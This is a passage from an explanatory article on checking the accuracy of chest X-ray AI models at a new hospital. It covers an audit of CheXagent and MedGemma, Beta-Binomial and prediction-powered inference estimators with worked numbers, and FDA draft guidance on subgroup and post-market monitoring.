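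The false negative rates varied even more. CheXagent missed between 8% and 44% of positive cases at MIMIC-CXR, depending on the finding. At PadChest, it missed every positive case for five findings and 89% for the sixth. MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 judgments at PadChest, so it missed every positive case there.

Yu and colleagues tested 36 differences across two models for each kind of error, and found that 23 of the false positive differences and 24 of the false negative ones were statistically significant. Of the 17 false positive differences that were significant for at least one model, only 6 were significant for both. A hospital therefore can't assume that a second model will fail where the first one did.

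These figures measure agreement with each institution's own labels, which software extracted from written reports using methods that differed between institutions. At MIMIC-CXR, the software often produced no definite label, so only 3,912 of MedGemma's 18,547 judgments could be scored. A human reader's agreement with the labels was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Some of the differences between institutions may therefore come from the labels or the patients rather than the models.

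### Ten ways to use the labels

With 25 to 200 local labels, a hospital can estimate overall accuracy, but it has few labels for each finding. The audit compared ten ways of estimating how often a verdict agrees with the label. Most of them make a separate estimate for each group, such as "effusion, reported present". Each of the three institutions served in turn as the new site, with the other two as sources.

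The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the verdict agrees and 0.64 if it doesn't. Calibration error measures the difference, in points, between estimated and actual agreement within bands of similar estimates. Both are averages over two models, three institutions and four label budgets.

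| Estimator | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled rate for all verdicts | 10.9 | 0.118 |
| *Borrowing structure across institutions* | | |
| Logistic model: verdict, institution and finding | 12.5 | 0.120 |
| The same, with a separate effect for each finding at each institution (HD-Cal) | 11.4 | 0.116 |
| HD-Cal with more weight on local labels | 5.9 | 0.087 |
| Hierarchical model that learns how much to pool | 9.2 | 0.109 |
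| Adaptive shrinkage towards source rates | 9.2 | 0.108 |
| The same, with a fixed amount of shrinkage | 9.3 | 0.109 |
| *Estimating each group from local counts* | | |
| Adaptive shrinkage without the source rates | 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Logistic model on local labels only | 5.8 | 0.086 |
| Beta-Binomial | 5.4 | 0.085 |

Yu and colleagues report that all three methods that rely on local counts have a lower calibration error than any of the six that borrow. But the smallest gap is 0.1 points, and rerunning the logistic models with a newer version of the software changed some of their calibration errors by up to 23 points. The two families overlap on the Brier score, because the weighted version of HD-Cal beats adaptive shrinkage without the source rates.

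The family names also make the methods sound more different than they are. The local logistic model is the only one that uses no data from the other institutions. The Beta-Binomial estimate starts from an expectation based almost entirely on their data. The success of weighted HD-Cal suggests that source data do little harm as long as the local labels have enough weight.

MedGemma at MIMIC-CXR shows what happens when they don't. The model agreed with the labels on 97.0% of judgments at the other two institutions, where most findings were absent and it rarely reported any, but on only 60.2% at MIMIC-CXR. The pooled rate combines 41,403 source judgments with 200 local ones:

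$$\frac{41{,}403\times0.970+200\times0.602}{41{,}603}\approx 0.968.$$

This is 36.6 points too high, which matches the calibration error Yu and colleagues report for this case. If the hospital had averaged its own 200 labels, its estimate of overall agreement would have been off by about 3 points on average. HD-Cal's calibration error was 20.9 points here, and the Beta-Binomial's was 7.8.

Most of the advantage of local counts comes from MIMIC-CXR, where the Beta-Binomial's Brier score was better than HD-Cal's by 0.084. It was better by only 0.008 at OpenI and slightly worse at PadChest. Three institutions are too few to show that the pattern would hold elsewhere.

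The audit also tested whether a hospital could choose among seven of the methods by checking which had done best at the other two institutions. This procedure had a Brier score of 0.108, worse than always using either the Beta-Binomial or the local logistic model. The test was hard because each choice was based on only two institutions.

### The Beta-Binomial estimate with numbers

The Beta-Binomial method treats past experience as a number of imaginary labels and adds the real ones. If $y$ of $n$ local verdicts in a group agree with the labels, the estimate is

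$$\hat P=\frac{y+\mu\kappa}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v}-1,$$

where $\mu$ is the average agreement rate over all groups, $v$ is the variance of those rates, and $\kappa$ is the number of imaginary labels (at least 1 in the audit). Suppose the average is 90% and the rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Then $v = 0.0225$ and $\kappa = 3$. If the hospital has eight labels for "effusion, reported present" and four of the verdicts agree, the estimate is

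$$\frac{4+2.7}{8+3}\approx 61\%.$$

The local labels alone would give 50%, and the other groups would give 90%. With 40 agreements out of 80, the estimate would be 51%, so the imaginary labels would have little effect on it.

If the rates had varied by only 5 points, $\kappa$ would be 35, and four agreements out of eight would give 83%. The method therefore adjusts slowly to local labels when the earlier hospitals were alike and the new one is different. In the audit, $v$ included the chance variation in each group's rate, which made $v$ too large and $\kappa$ too small. This gave the local labels more weight, which probably helped at MIMIC-CXR.

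The method also gives an interval for the number of agreements among further cases. In the audit, the 95% intervals contained the true number 87.0% of the time, and only 78.2% of the time at MIMIC-CXR. A hospital should treat such an interval as somewhat too narrow.

### Prediction-powered inference

All ten methods assign the same estimate to every verdict in a group. When Yu and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers and recorded the models' probabilities, confidence helped separate right answers from wrong (an AUC of 80 for MedGemma and 74 for CheXagent). A hospital that can see the confidences may therefore want to combine those for all its scans with its few labels.

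*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. Let $f$ be a guess at whether an answer is right, such as the model's confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled scans, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i).$$

Suppose the hospital labels 50 random scans. The model is right on 39 of them, or 78%, and its average confidence on them is 87%, so it is 9 points overconfident. Its average confidence on the other 1,950 scans is 88%. The PPI estimate is 88 − 9 = 79%.

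This is the same calculation as DoC, but it measures overconfidence at the hospital instead of on the source data. The margin correction that Pouget and colleagues propose for the suitability filter uses local labels in a similar way.

PPI is unbiased even if the confidences are badly wrong, but only under the conditions listed in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, so labels from another hospital wouldn't qualify. The developers must also have trained the predictor on other data, and its inputs must be available for every case.

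#### When it beats the labels alone

Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a smaller error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an exact variance formula for guesses that are either "right" or "wrong", such as those from a second model that checks the first. The next table applies the formula to a model with 80% accuracy at a site with 50 labelled scans and 1,950 unlabelled ones.

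| Second model's judgments | Average error of PPI, in points | Labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 85% of wrong ones | 3.1 | 108 |
| Accepts 90%, rejects 70% | 4.3 | 56 |
| Accepts 80%, rejects 50% | 5.8 | 31 |

The 50 labels alone give an estimate that is off by 4.5 points on average. Adding a very good checker more than doubles the labels' value, a fairly good one adds almost nothing, and a poor one makes the estimate worse.

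A common remedy is to multiply the guesses by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i+\lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. With very many unlabelled scans, the best $\lambda$ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. Suppose the model is 80% accurate and its confidence is calibrated, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes then have a standard deviation of 40 points, so the correlation is 0.5 and the hospital would need a quarter fewer labels, 31 instead of 41. If the guesses are uninformative, the number of labels needed doesn't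 fall, and the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to the ordinary ones.

The hospital doesn't know the best $\lambda$, though. A version called PPI++ estimates it from the labels, and its developers wrote that the resulting intervals "always improve" on those from labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is true only for large samples. With few labels, the estimate of $\lambda$ is itself noisy and can add more error than the guesses remove. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation is above

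$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}},$$

which is 0.45 for 7 labels, 0.24 for 20 and 0.14 for 50.

Using the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate accuracy also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging. This raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.21 for 50.

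Right-or-wrong outcomes aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a guide. In an example with yes-or-no data, Mani and colleagues compared methods across a plausible range of quality for the guesses. PPI++ was best throughout the range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. In their experiments on real datasets, PPI++ sometimes did worse than using the labels alone. A hospital with only a dozen labels should probably just count how many predictions are right, unless it has good reason to trust the model's confidences.

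### When labels come too late

Some labels take time no matter how much a hospital pays. Labels for a model that predicts death within 14 days take two weeks to arrive, and labels for a model that predicts whether a cancer will return may take years. Rare diseases also cause delays. At 100 scans a week, the 820 labels from the sensitivity example would take more than eight weeks to collect.

Labels can also go out of date. When Yu and colleagues switched from asking the models for a statement on each finding to asking yes-or-no questions about the same images, accuracy fell by 3.0 points for one model and 11.4 for the other. In their procedure, a hospital starts again with new labels whenever the model, the institution or the way of asking changes.

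A hospital in this position can estimate current accuracy from old labels and current confidences. If it measured 9 points of overconfidence in January and average confidence has fallen to 84% by June, its estimate of June accuracy is 75%. This is DoC with the hospital's own earlier data as the source. It assumes that overconfidence hasn't changed since January. That seems more plausible than assuming overconfidence is the same at two different hospitals, but it can still be wrong if patients or diagnostic practice change.

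Until a site has local labels, a label-free estimate or alarm may be the only evidence of the model's accuracy there. It can help a health service decide which hospital's data to label first, but a reassuring result shouldn't replace the labels once they become available.

### What the US regulator has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including those that use AI. Its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), warns that acceptable performance in some subgroups can hide lower performance in others when a study looks only at overall results. The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan subgroup analyses, which should generally cover clinical site and equipment as well as age, sex, race and ethnicity.

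These are the sites in the manufacturer's study, so a hospital outside the study doesn't get its own figure. Even a site in the study may have few patients. The FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" in each subgroup but doesn't ask for enough to support a statistical test unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A site with 41 patients would have the 12-point margin calculated above.

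The FDA recommends a plan for detecting changes in a device's performance after it goes on sale, and their possible causes, such as different patients, a different disease prevalence or corrupted inputs. It warns that users may not notice a decline when the model makes a prognosis, because different staff may see the patient later. The FDA generally doesn't require a plan for a 510(k), the application for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, unless the rules for that type of device include that requirement. It may require one for new types of device and for those that need full premarket approval.

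The FDA marks the guidance as non-binding and not for implementation. Finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring performance in real use, the FDA observes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinical environment. It asks which measures, data sources and warning signs hospitals and companies already use, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. The FDA also asks about monitoring after sale in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is open for comment until October 19, 2026. The FDA says both documents are for discussion and don't set out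 its expectations, so neither requires local labels.
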